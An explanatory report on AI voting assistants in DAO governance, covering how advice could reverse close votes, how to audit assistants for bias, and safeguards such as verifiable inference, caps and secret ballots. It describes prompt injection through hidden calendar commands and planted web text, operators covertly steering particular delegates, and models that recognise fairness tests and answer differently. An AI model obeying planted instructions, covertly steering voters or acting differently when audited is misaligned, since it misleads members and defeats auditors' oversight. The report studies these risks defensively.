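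The net share can also make the required effect look smaller than it is, because it is a fraction of all the reliant voting power, including the part already on the losing side. If the assistant's users split 53 to 47 like everyone else, a net 10% means that about 19% of those on the winning side must change their minds.

The next table shows how much net switching would produce a tie, assuming that the assistant's users initially split like other voters. Any more switching would reverse the result.

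| Original result | 10% of votes rely on the assistant | 20% rely on it | 40% rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.8 to 48.2 (Proposal 289) | 18% | 9% | 4.6% |
| 53 to 47 | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 60 to 40 | Not possible | 50% | 25% |
| 84.4 to 15.6 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

The last row uses the winning option's average share in the DAOs that Cong and colleagues studied. Even if the assistant changed the vote of every supporter who used it, it could not reverse that result unless its users cast more than 40.8% of the votes. This kind of steering is therefore a danger mainly in contested votes. These made up fewer than one in twenty proposals in Capponi and colleagues' sample, but they include some of the decisions that members care about most.

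No study of a DAO assistant has reported the two numbers used in the formula. Research on proxy advisers gives a rough upper benchmark. If 20 percentage points of votes really depend on whether ISS recommends for or against a proposal, the left side of the formula is 20%, five times the figure in the first example. That would reverse any result closer than 70 to 30. But the 20 points are the difference between a favourable and an unfavourable recommendation, and the effect of a recommendation compared with none would be smaller.

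A new vote prompted by a reminder shifts the margin half as much as a vote of the same size that switches sides. To reverse a 53 to 47 result with reminders, the losing side needs new votes worth more than the full margin of 6% of the votes cast. That can still be a small share of the tokens that did not vote. If holders have 100 million tokens and vote with 10 million, the losing side is behind by 600,000 votes, or 0.67% of the 90 million unused tokens. An operator that sent reminders only to likely opponents could reverse the result without persuading anyone to switch sides.

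### When a few delegates use one tool

Votes in a DAO often move in large blocks, but the formula treats voting power as moving smoothly. Suppose again that a proposal has 53% support, and that supporters with 40% of all votes use the same assistant. Each user has the same chance of switching, independently of the others. The 40% might belong to 4,000 small holders with equal shares, or to four delegates with 10% each.

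| Chance that each user switches | Chance of reversal with 4,000 small holders | Chance of reversal with four delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost none | 18.5% |
| 10% | Almost certain | 34.4% |

If each small holder has a 5% chance of switching, the result is very close to 51 to 49 and the proposal passes. With four delegates, one switch defeats the proposal 43 to 57, and the chance that at least one switches is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At a 10% chance, the small holders almost always reverse the result, while the delegates do so only about a third of the time. Concentrating votes in a few delegates can therefore make a weak influence more likely to reverse the result and a stronger one less likely to.

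Delegates who use the same tool may not switch their votes independently. If the same misleading sentence convinces all four or none, a 5% chance of an error gives a 5% chance of reversal, but a reversed vote ends 13 to 87. That looks like a broad consensus, although it comes from one mistake. In this example, four delegates with four different tools would reverse the result more often, but the vote would stay closer and the disagreement would be visible.

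Deliberate steering is easier when there are few users to persuade. Someone trying to sway four delegates can study what each one cares about and needs to convince only one, whereas an argument aimed at thousands of small holders has to work on many of them. In Cong and colleagues' data, the largest voter held 37.5% of the votes on the average proposal. If that voter is on the winning side of a 53% to 47% vote and switches on an assistant's advice, the result becomes 15.5% to 84.5%. The operator's user statistics would show one affected member out of perhaps hundreds.

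An assistant's influence is better measured by the voting power its users control than by how many users it has. That voting power includes tokens delegated to them by holders who have never heard of the tool.

### Fewer tools after x23 and Tally

Members have less choice of specialised tools than they had in mid-2025. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, x23.ai shut down on 21 September 2025, saying it would move to products with "clearer, repeatable value and healthier unit economics". x23.ai had collected and summarised material from 29 DAOs. Tally announced on 17 March 2026 that it was also closing.

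Tally had mostly provided voting websites, which hundreds of organisations used. Its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, wrote that governance software for decentralised protocols could not yet support a venture-backed business. The company had also abandoned a sale of its own token because it was not confident it could keep its promises to buyers. Some small DAOs may have missed the announcement because Tally had never collected their contact details.

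The larger clients had to find replacements. ZKsync, another network that runs on top of Ethereum, held its on-chain votes through Tally, and a member asked in *[RFC] Governance Platform Migration & Staking Continuity* whether its foundation had a plan. At Arbitrum, the foundation worked with Offchain Labs, the company that develops the network, on a new voting site. Arbitrum Foundation's *Governance UI Update* says Snapshot also added Arbitrum's on-chain votes to its own site as a backup. In its farewell to the DAO, Tally questioned the cost of rebuilding tested software at such short notice.

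Arbitrum's members have two places to vote, so a technical failure at one is less serious. But one of the sites now comes from organisations with their own interests in Arbitrum's decisions. If they added AI summaries, some would describe proposals that affect the organisations themselves. Tally also had an interest in satisfying its clients, but it served hundreds of DAOs and depended less on the outcome of any one vote.

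Among the remaining suppliers, Agora has become more important. Its listing on Ethereum's website, *Agora*, names Uniswap, Optimism and ENS as users. *Lessons Learned* reports that Agora merged with a competitor, Boardroom, in January 2025, and that DAOs with more than $30 billion in assets now use the combined platform. It also credits Snapshot with 96% of off-chain DAO voting. A company that runs a voting site doesn't necessarily advise voters, but it could give its own assistant an advantage by placing it next to the vote button, where many members would use it without comparing others.

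*Lessons Learned* also lists Optimism's GovGPT as live and open-source, and members can get help outside Snapshot and Agora by pasting a proposal into any public chatbot. Having more assistants to choose from does not necessarily give members more independent advice, since many products run on models from the same few companies. GovGPT and DAO-AI, for example, both used OpenAI models. Two delegates who consult different tools may therefore get advice that leans the same way.

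Hall describes a similar risk for shareholders. ISS and Glass Lewis control more than 90% of the proxy advice market, and he imagines three AI systems taking over 80% of proxy votes within five years. Campaigners would need to influence only those three systems instead of many investors. A DAO could reach this concentration sooner, because it has far fewer active voters and most of them already use the same websites.

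### Voters without an assistant

A defender of AI assistance could reply that these concerns hold assistants to an ideal that DAOs have never met. Proposal authors choose the options and their order. Large holders often decide the result, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Fortune (2026). Delegates tell their followers what to think. Balietti and colleagues also cite research in which late voters were more likely to support the leading option.

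A dispute at Aave shows how a result can be changed without AI. Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol, asked the DAO for up to $42.5 million and 75,000 AAVE. The request passed an informal poll with 52% support, according to Bankless' *Aave Chan Initiative (ACI) Announces Shutdown Following Governance Rift*. ACI then announced its departure. Cointelegraph's *Aave Delegate ACI Winds Down After Temp Check Vote* reports ACI's claim that addresses linked to Aave Labs decided the vote on the company's own budget. This accusation comes from one side of the dispute, but if it is right, the recipient's own tokens had more effect than any summary or recommendation.

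The reply is correct about the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about political persuasion, where the benefit of AI depends on whether its information is better than what people would otherwise get. An assistant that told members how many votes the author held and listed the objections to her proposal might reduce her advantage, even if it was slightly biased. Small holders would probably gain the most, since they have the least time to look up these facts.

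An assistant doesn't necessarily replace the influence of proposal authors and large token holders. If it summarises an author's description and repeats her preferred option, it passes her framing on to people who might never have read the proposal. A large holder can also run an assistant or pay for one, and so influence other voters as well as casting its own votes. No study has measured whether members who use an assistant follow authors and large holders less than other members do.

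The older kinds of steering are also easier to trace, at least in part. Snapshot normally shows who wrote a proposal and how that person voted. Holders can withdraw their tokens from a delegate whose votes they dislike. It is often secret who owns an address, so members can argue about who controlled the votes at Aave, but ACI could at least point to the addresses it objected to. If an assistant had persuaded other delegates to cast the same votes, the public record would show only that those delegates had changed their minds.

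## Testing an assistant for bias and limiting its influence

Voting records don't show what an assistant told its users, but anyone who can use the assistant can test it. An auditor can give it two versions of a proposal that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the author's name. If the recommendation changes, the assistant may be biased. Its answers may also vary when the proposal stays the same, so the auditor has to measure that variation too.

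### Setting up the test

The auditor needs a few hundred proposals. Past proposals are realistic, but the model may remember how the votes ended, so she adds some invented ones. Many should be close decisions, because an assistant will probably approve a routine renewal whoever proposes it. She then makes copies of each proposal with a single change:

- a different author's name
- no endorsements
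- the options in a different order
- the same content in different words

The tester has to judge which details are irrelevant. If a security firm has checked the code and endorses the proposal, its endorsement is evidence, and removing it could reasonably change the assistant's advice. A bare statement that a well-known delegate supports the proposal is a better candidate for removal.

Two numbers summarise the results:

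flip rate = changed recommendations ÷ proposals tested

net tilt = (changes from approve to reject − changes from reject to approve) ÷ proposals tested

The flip rate measures how often the feature matters, and the net tilt measures whether it pushes the advice in one direction.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on short invented cases from ten fields. On average, changing the prestige of a source reversed 5.8% of decisions, changing positive wording to negative reversed 5.0%, and changing a person's name or background reversed 2.2%. In finance, changing prestige reversed 22.6% and changing wording reversed 20.4%. One model, for example, changed its advice from "buy" to "hold" when the same company figures came from a retail investor's blog instead of a top analyst at JP Morgan. Finance is the closest comparison to DAO proposals, which often concern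 money and name prominent supporters. However, each finance figure comes from only about 110 pairs of answers, so the true rate for prestige could be anywhere from 16% to 31%.

### Measuring ordinary variation

Basu and Chakraborty estimated ordinary variation at about 5% from 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Three of the 11 models had overall flip rates of 1.1% to 1.3% in the main test, so that estimate can't be right for every model, and each assistant needs its own baseline.

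The simplest baseline comes from asking an assistant the same question twice. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage in emergency departments, did this with 500 cases, using the setting meant to minimise randomness.

A bias test should also measure how the model reacts to harmless changes in wording, which repeating the same question can't show. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Without the paraphrase test, the effect of the swap would look like gender bias. In another experiment, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger effect than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

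The control should also change about as much text as the test does. For one question about medical care, Yang and colleagues found that the flip rate rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the text to 14% when they changed 60%. If removing the endorsements deletes 50 words, the auditor should compare the result with that of a harmless edit of about 50 words.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests an assistant on 200 proposals and gets these invented results:

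| Change to the proposal | Approve to reject | Reject to approve | Flip rate | Net tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 7 | 7 | 7% | 0 points |
| Neutral passage of similar length removed | 14 | 12 | 13% | 1 point |
| Endorsements removed | 30 | 12 | 21% | 9 points |

Removing the endorsements changed 42 recommendations, or 21%. Of these, 30 moved away from approval and 12 moved towards it, so the endorsements had added a net 18 approvals, or 9 percentage points. The 12 changes towards approval are probably ordinary variation, since removing a neutral passage caused just as many. The bias appears in the 30 changes away from approval, since removing the neutral passage caused only 14 of those.

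McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the imbalance could be chance. It uses only the proposals whose recommendation changed. If endorsements had no consistent effect, the 42 changes would split about evenly, with 21 in each direction. The test statistic is

(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 324 ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

An imbalance this large would arise by chance about 0.55% of the time, or 0.8% by an exact calculation, which is better for small samples. But if the auditor tests 20 features this way, one or two may well look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so she needs a stricter one.

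The average can hide where the changes occur. If 40 of the proposals are contested and 24 of the changes are among them, the flip rate is 60% for contested proposals and 11% for the rest. The first number matters more because advice can most easily reverse contested votes.

Users can also change a chatbot's advice by disagreeing with it. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of calling the critic an expert. The auditor asks the model to reconsider its answer, then repeats the test while telling it that someone disagrees, and again while telling it that an expert disagrees, without giving reasons in either case. If the model changes its answer 4%, 10% and 18% of the time, then 4% is the rate without disagreement, disagreement adds six percentage points, and the expert label adds another eight. In a DAO, the expert could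 be a prominent delegate.

### What a flip rate misses

A low flip rate does not mean that the advice is good. An assistant that approves every proposal has a flip rate of zero.

The flip rate also doesn't count changes too small to switch the answer between yes and no. If a model's probability of recommending approval falls from 95% to 85% when the author's name changes, its most likely answer is still "approve". Yang and colleagues found this pattern when a model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase did, but it consistently moved the underlying scores towards the stereotype. The auditor can measure such shifts directly if she can see the model's probabilities. Many commercial models don't provide them, so she may have to repeat each question many times and count the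 answers.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models job applications, loan applications and medical cases. When the candidates in a group were identical except for their names, the models ranked them all equal. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That rate was only 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. An auditor should therefore present one version of a proposal per session and mix the tests with ordinary questions.

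She should also test every format the assistant offers, such as a recommendation, a score and a ranking, because a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the others. To check that the audit works, she can instruct a copy of the assistant to favour one author and see whether the audit detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases in their data for this purpose and recovered the large ones, but could not distinguish the smallest from zero.

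The flip rate also misses omissions in summaries, which is a more serious gap. If the assistant left out the main objection every time, whoever the author was, the flip rate would be zero. To detect omissions, people who know the proposals must list the important facts before they see the summaries. Suppose they list three facts in favour and three against for each of 50 proposals. If the summaries include 120 of the 150 favourable facts but only 75 of the unfavourable ones, the assistant is slanted even if every sentence it writes is true. This test takes far more human work than counting changed recommendations, and the people making the lists can be biased too.

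An audit can also miss steering aimed at particular users. If an operator gives honest answers to everyone except the largest delegate, test accounts won't reveal the steering. The auditor could instead ask real users for records of their conversations. If the assistant has 500 users and the auditor picks 50 at random, there is a 90% chance of missing the delegate. If the auditor picks users in proportion to their voting power and the delegate has 37.5% of it, ten draws have a 99% chance of including the delegate at least once (1 − 0.625^10). Users would have to agree to share private conversations, though, and the auditor would still need to distinguish steering from personal advice the user asked for.

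### Separating facts from the decision

If an audit finds a bias, the operator can have the language model extract the relevant facts into a fixed form and let ordinary software apply published rules to them. Famous names have less influence because the form has no place for them. Basu and Chakraborty tested this with nine models, and the flip rate fell for seven, in one case from 5.5% to zero. But GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently. In finance, the average flip rate was still about 10% for both prestige and wording.

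Fixed rules also cannot handle a proposal that their author did not foresee, so they suit a routine change to a deposit cap better than a new partnership. The model can still be biased when it extracts information from a proposal, since an endorsement may lead it to record a project's finances as "strong".

### Publishing instructions, funding and sources

Members need the operator's instructions, the exact model version and the list of sources to repeat an audit. Publishing these is easy and makes it harder for an operator to tell the model to favour a proposer, but it also lets proposers test their drafts against the same instructions. As a compromise, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of the instructions before the vote and the full text afterwards, so that members can check that the two match. This works only if the operator changes the instructions between votes, because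 proposers can reuse what they learn from the published text.

Companies can update a model without changing its product name, so last month's audit may describe a version that is no longer in use. The operator should use a fixed version where possible and repeat the audit after each change.

Funding disclosure should cover grants, clients, token holdings and delegated voting power, and it should appear next to the advice it might affect. It can expose conflicts of interest, but it may not protect users who see it. In the book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly. Disclosure is more useful to an auditor, who can compare the advice on a sponsor's proposals with the advice on similar proposals from others. It won't reveal payments to an anonymous address or an operator's hope of getting a grant later.

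Links to the source text let readers check a summary's claims. This helps them catch invented facts but does little to reveal omissions, because every link in a one-sided summary can be correct. Readers also have to open the links, which takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

### Proving which model ran

An operator could publish one set of instructions and secretly use another. *Toward Web 4.0* compares three ways to prevent this:

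- **Cryptographic proof.** The operator's computer produces a mathematical proof that a particular model turned a particular input into the published answer. This requires no trust in the operator, but it is slow. For a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, a proof takes up to 15 minutes. For a smaller model, with 8 billion, another system takes 150 seconds for each word or part of a word.
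- **A challenge period.** Others accept the answer unless someone repeats the calculation and disputes it within a set time. This works with somewhat larger models than proofs can handle comfortably, but at least one honest person has to check.
- **Secure hardware.** The model runs in a sealed part of a chip, which signs a statement of what it ran. This is fast and already in use, but users must trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection of some Intel chips.

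According to the survey, cryptographic proofs are far too slow for interactive agents. DAO votes, however, usually last several days. Proving a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) at 150 seconds per token would take about 17 hours, which could still leave time before the poll closes. The bigger problem is that the operator would have to use a small model, which may give worse advice.

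None of these methods shows that the advice was fair. A proof can confirm that the published model produced the answer from the published instructions, but the model may be biased and the input may omit the main objection to the proposal. If the answers vary at random, the operator could run the model ten times, publish the answer that suits the operator best and prove that the model produced it. To prevent this, the operator must commit to the source of randomness in advance. Some cryptographic proofs keep the model secret, so members would know that the same model ran each time but could not examine it.

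### Several independent assistants

A second assistant can expose an error or a bias in the first. If three assistants each give the wrong advice 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

An auditor can measure how often two assistants fail on the same test cases. If each fails on 20 of 200 cases and their errors are independent, both should fail on about two of the same cases. If both fail on 15 of the same cases, the second opinion adds little, even if the products come from different companies. Assistants are more likely to be independent if they use different underlying models, have different operators and collect their sources separately. Even so, they may all read the same misleading proposal, and one planted instruction (a prompt injection) may work on several models.

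Running several assistants costs more than running one and gives voters more to read. Voters may also pick whichever assistant agrees with them. A voting site can reduce this selective reading by showing all the recommendations together and giving the most space to the points where they differ, since voters most need to check those.

### Caps, delays and vetoes

A DAO can limit how many votes it delegates to an AI agent, as Arbitrum did with Event Horizon, or have the agent abstain from close votes. *Toward Web 4.0* recommends a cap that covers all agents together. The cap has to take turnout into account, because agents that hold 5% of all voting power and always vote will cast half the votes when total turnout is 10%.

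The blockchain also does not record whether a person or a program controls an address, so such a cap depends on agents identifying themselves. The cap does not limit the influence of assistants, which hold no voting power, so an assistant's measured share is zero even if delegates with 40% of the votes follow it.

A time lock limits damage by delaying execution after a vote. Members can use the delay to run the payload again, look for facts that the summary left out and withdraw their money. The delay also slows urgent repairs, such as a fix for a security flaw that an attacker has already found. It can't help with harm that nobody notices until after execution.

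Veto holders can stop a proposal that passed because of a misleading summary, but they can also block one that members understood and wanted. A DAO can narrow this power by allowing vetoes only for stated reasons, such as a mismatch between the proposal's description and its code. Veto holders should not rely on the same assistant as the voters, because a summary that misled the voters could mislead them too.

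### Hidden tallies and secret ballots

By default, a Snapshot ballot shows the author's identity, each vote and the running tally while voting is open. Balietti and colleagues argue that these defaults are governance choices, not neutral interface details. Snapshot also lets DAOs encrypt votes until the poll closes. Several keyholders each hold part of the decryption key and release it afterwards.

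Hiding the tally stops voters from following the side that is ahead and stops an assistant from using an early lead as evidence that a proposal is good. An operator also has more trouble working out how many more people it needs to persuade. However, opponents lose the warning of a sudden surge of votes, and enough keyholders working together could still read the votes early. An operator that runs voting agents knows how they voted, so hiding the tally from everyone else could increase its advantage.

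A secret ballot also keeps individual votes hidden after the poll closes. Its main purpose is to prevent bribery and coercion, since a buyer has less reason to pay for a vote she cannot check. Buterin's February 2026 plan for personal agents included zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose, according to MEXC. The voting system must also prevent voters from proving how they voted, or they could still sell their votes by showing a receipt. A voter who uses an agent might instead show the buyer the instructions she gave it.

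Token voting makes it harder to keep votes secret because people hold different amounts. Suppose three members with 5, 20 and 70 tokens vote, and the result is 75 to 20. Anyone who knows their holdings can work out that the members with 5 and 70 tokens voted together and the member with 20 voted against them.

Secret ballots also prevent token holders from judging delegates by their votes, and auditors from checking whether delegates followed an assistant's advice. A DAO could publish only the delegates' votes, but delegates would then remain open to bribes. Secrecy does little to counter biased advice, because the assistant influences voters before they vote.

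### Buterin's "info finance"

On 12 September 2025, the security entrepreneur Eito Miyamura showed how a calendar invitation with hidden commands could make ChatGPT reveal a user's private emails. Buterin replied the next day that this was why "naive 'AI governance' is a bad idea", as The Daily Hodl (2025) reported. If a single AI allocated a DAO's funds, an attacker who fooled it with planted instructions could take the whole budget.

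His alternative was "info finance", which he had introduced in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which the designer starts with a fact she wants to know and builds a market that rewards people for revealing it. For funding, this means an open market where anyone can contribute an AI model. CryptoSlate reports that anyone could trigger a spot check, which a human jury would judge with help from language models.

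Suppose a DAO wants to divide a budget among 1,000 projects, but a jury has time to study only 100. Competing models score all 1,000. The jury scores its 100, and the DAO gives more weight to models whose scores come close to the jury's. If a project's web page contains hidden instructions that mislead one model, the other models may still give the project a low score. A rival can also ask the jury to examine that project, and the misled model then loses influence because its score is far from the jury's.

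If the jury spot-checks 100 projects at random, a single manipulated project has a 90% chance of going unexamined. If ten have been manipulated, the jury has about a 65% chance of examining at least one. Buterin expects people with money at stake to look for any that the jury misses.

An Ethereum Foundation staff member describes a practical version in *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, which invites people to submit models to two competitions, one for allocating funds to Ethereum's open-source software and the other for identifying addresses used in Sybil attacks. The second is easier to judge because an address either was used in an attack or wasn't.

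Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, raised this difficulty in his reply to Buterin. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he pointed out that there may never be a correct answer to which project most deserves funding. An election market can pay out when officials announce the winner, but a funding market has to treat the jury's opinion as the answer, so it rewards models for predicting the jurors' views, including their prejudices. Kannan also thought developers would soon solve the problem of planted instructions, which would remove part of the case for the scheme. Hall's later trial on shareholder proposals, in which such instructions still worked on a recent model, suggests he was too optimistic.

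Jurors can also make mistakes or take bribes, and the language models that assist them may read the same planted text as the models they are judging. Small markets also have trouble attracting experts, who won't spend days on a question that might earn them a few hundred dollars, as Buterin acknowledged in his original essay. He answered that AI can do such work so cheaply that even a market with $10 of trading could produce fairly good information, according to Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance*. This prediction about costs does not show that the information would be good enough to allocate a DAO's budget.

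### Suggestion markets

Buterin's February 2026 proposal also included suggestion markets, which would help members decide what to read. As MEXC describes them, each proposal or argument has its own token, and people and AI agents bet on whether the DAO will accept it. If the DAO accepts it, the token's holders receive a reward.

Suppose a token costs $0.20 and pays $1 if a proposal passes. A trader who thinks the proposal has a 35% chance buys the token, expecting to gain 15 cents. Her purchase raises the price, which draws attention to the proposal. Tokens for spam proposals stay cheap because nobody expects those proposals to pass, so members can ignore them without reading them.

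The price reflects how likely the DAO is to accept a suggestion, not whether it should. A sound argument that large holders dislike will have a low price, so an assistant that ranks arguments by price will put it near the bottom. *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, an earlier proposal for moderating online posts, recognised this limit and recommended betting only for clear cases such as spam and scams. On subjective questions, it argued, a system should ask people what they think, not what they expect a moderator to decide.

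It also warned that whoever makes the final decision can profit by betting on it. In a token vote, that could be a large holder. For example, a holder with 5% of the DAO's governance tokens might have enough votes to pass a proposal that she knows would waste $100,000 of the treasury. Her share of the loss would be about $5,000. If she first bought 10,000 of the suggestion tokens at $0.20 each, she would pay $2,000 and receive $10,000 when the proposal passed, leaving her $3,000 better off overall. In practice, her purchases would raise the price and reduce the profit. Limits on bets would help only if she could not spread her bets over many addresses. The risk is realistic, because Balietti and colleagues cite evidence that proposal authors already trade on what they know about their own proposals.

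### What the EU AI Act covers

The voting provision in the European Union's AI Act probably doesn't apply to DAOs. Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of "an election or referendum" or how people vote in one. The Act doesn't define these terms, but the provision appears under the heading of justice and democratic processes, and recital 62 links it to the right to vote in Article 39 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which concerns elections to the European Parliament. A vote by token holders on an interest rate is much closer to a shareholder vote than to a public election.

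The duties for these high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 is broader and has applied since 2 February 2025. It isn't limited to elections, so it could cover a token vote, but only if the system uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which includes harm to financial interests under Recital 29.

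An assistant secretly instructed to persuade members to hand their treasury to a thief could meet all these conditions. A slightly slanted summary of a fee change almost certainly would not, because the harm would be too small. A bias from training, or an accidental omission, would be hard to describe as purposeful. If an outsider misled the assistant with planted text, the operator may not be responsible, since the recital makes an exception for causes outside the operator's control.

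Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has separately required companies that provide chatbots in the EU to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The article does not require them to say who paid for the assistant or what its instructions are. The Act can apply to operators outside the EU if people in the EU use the assistant's output, but regulators would first have to find the operator, which may be an anonymous group with no office or company.
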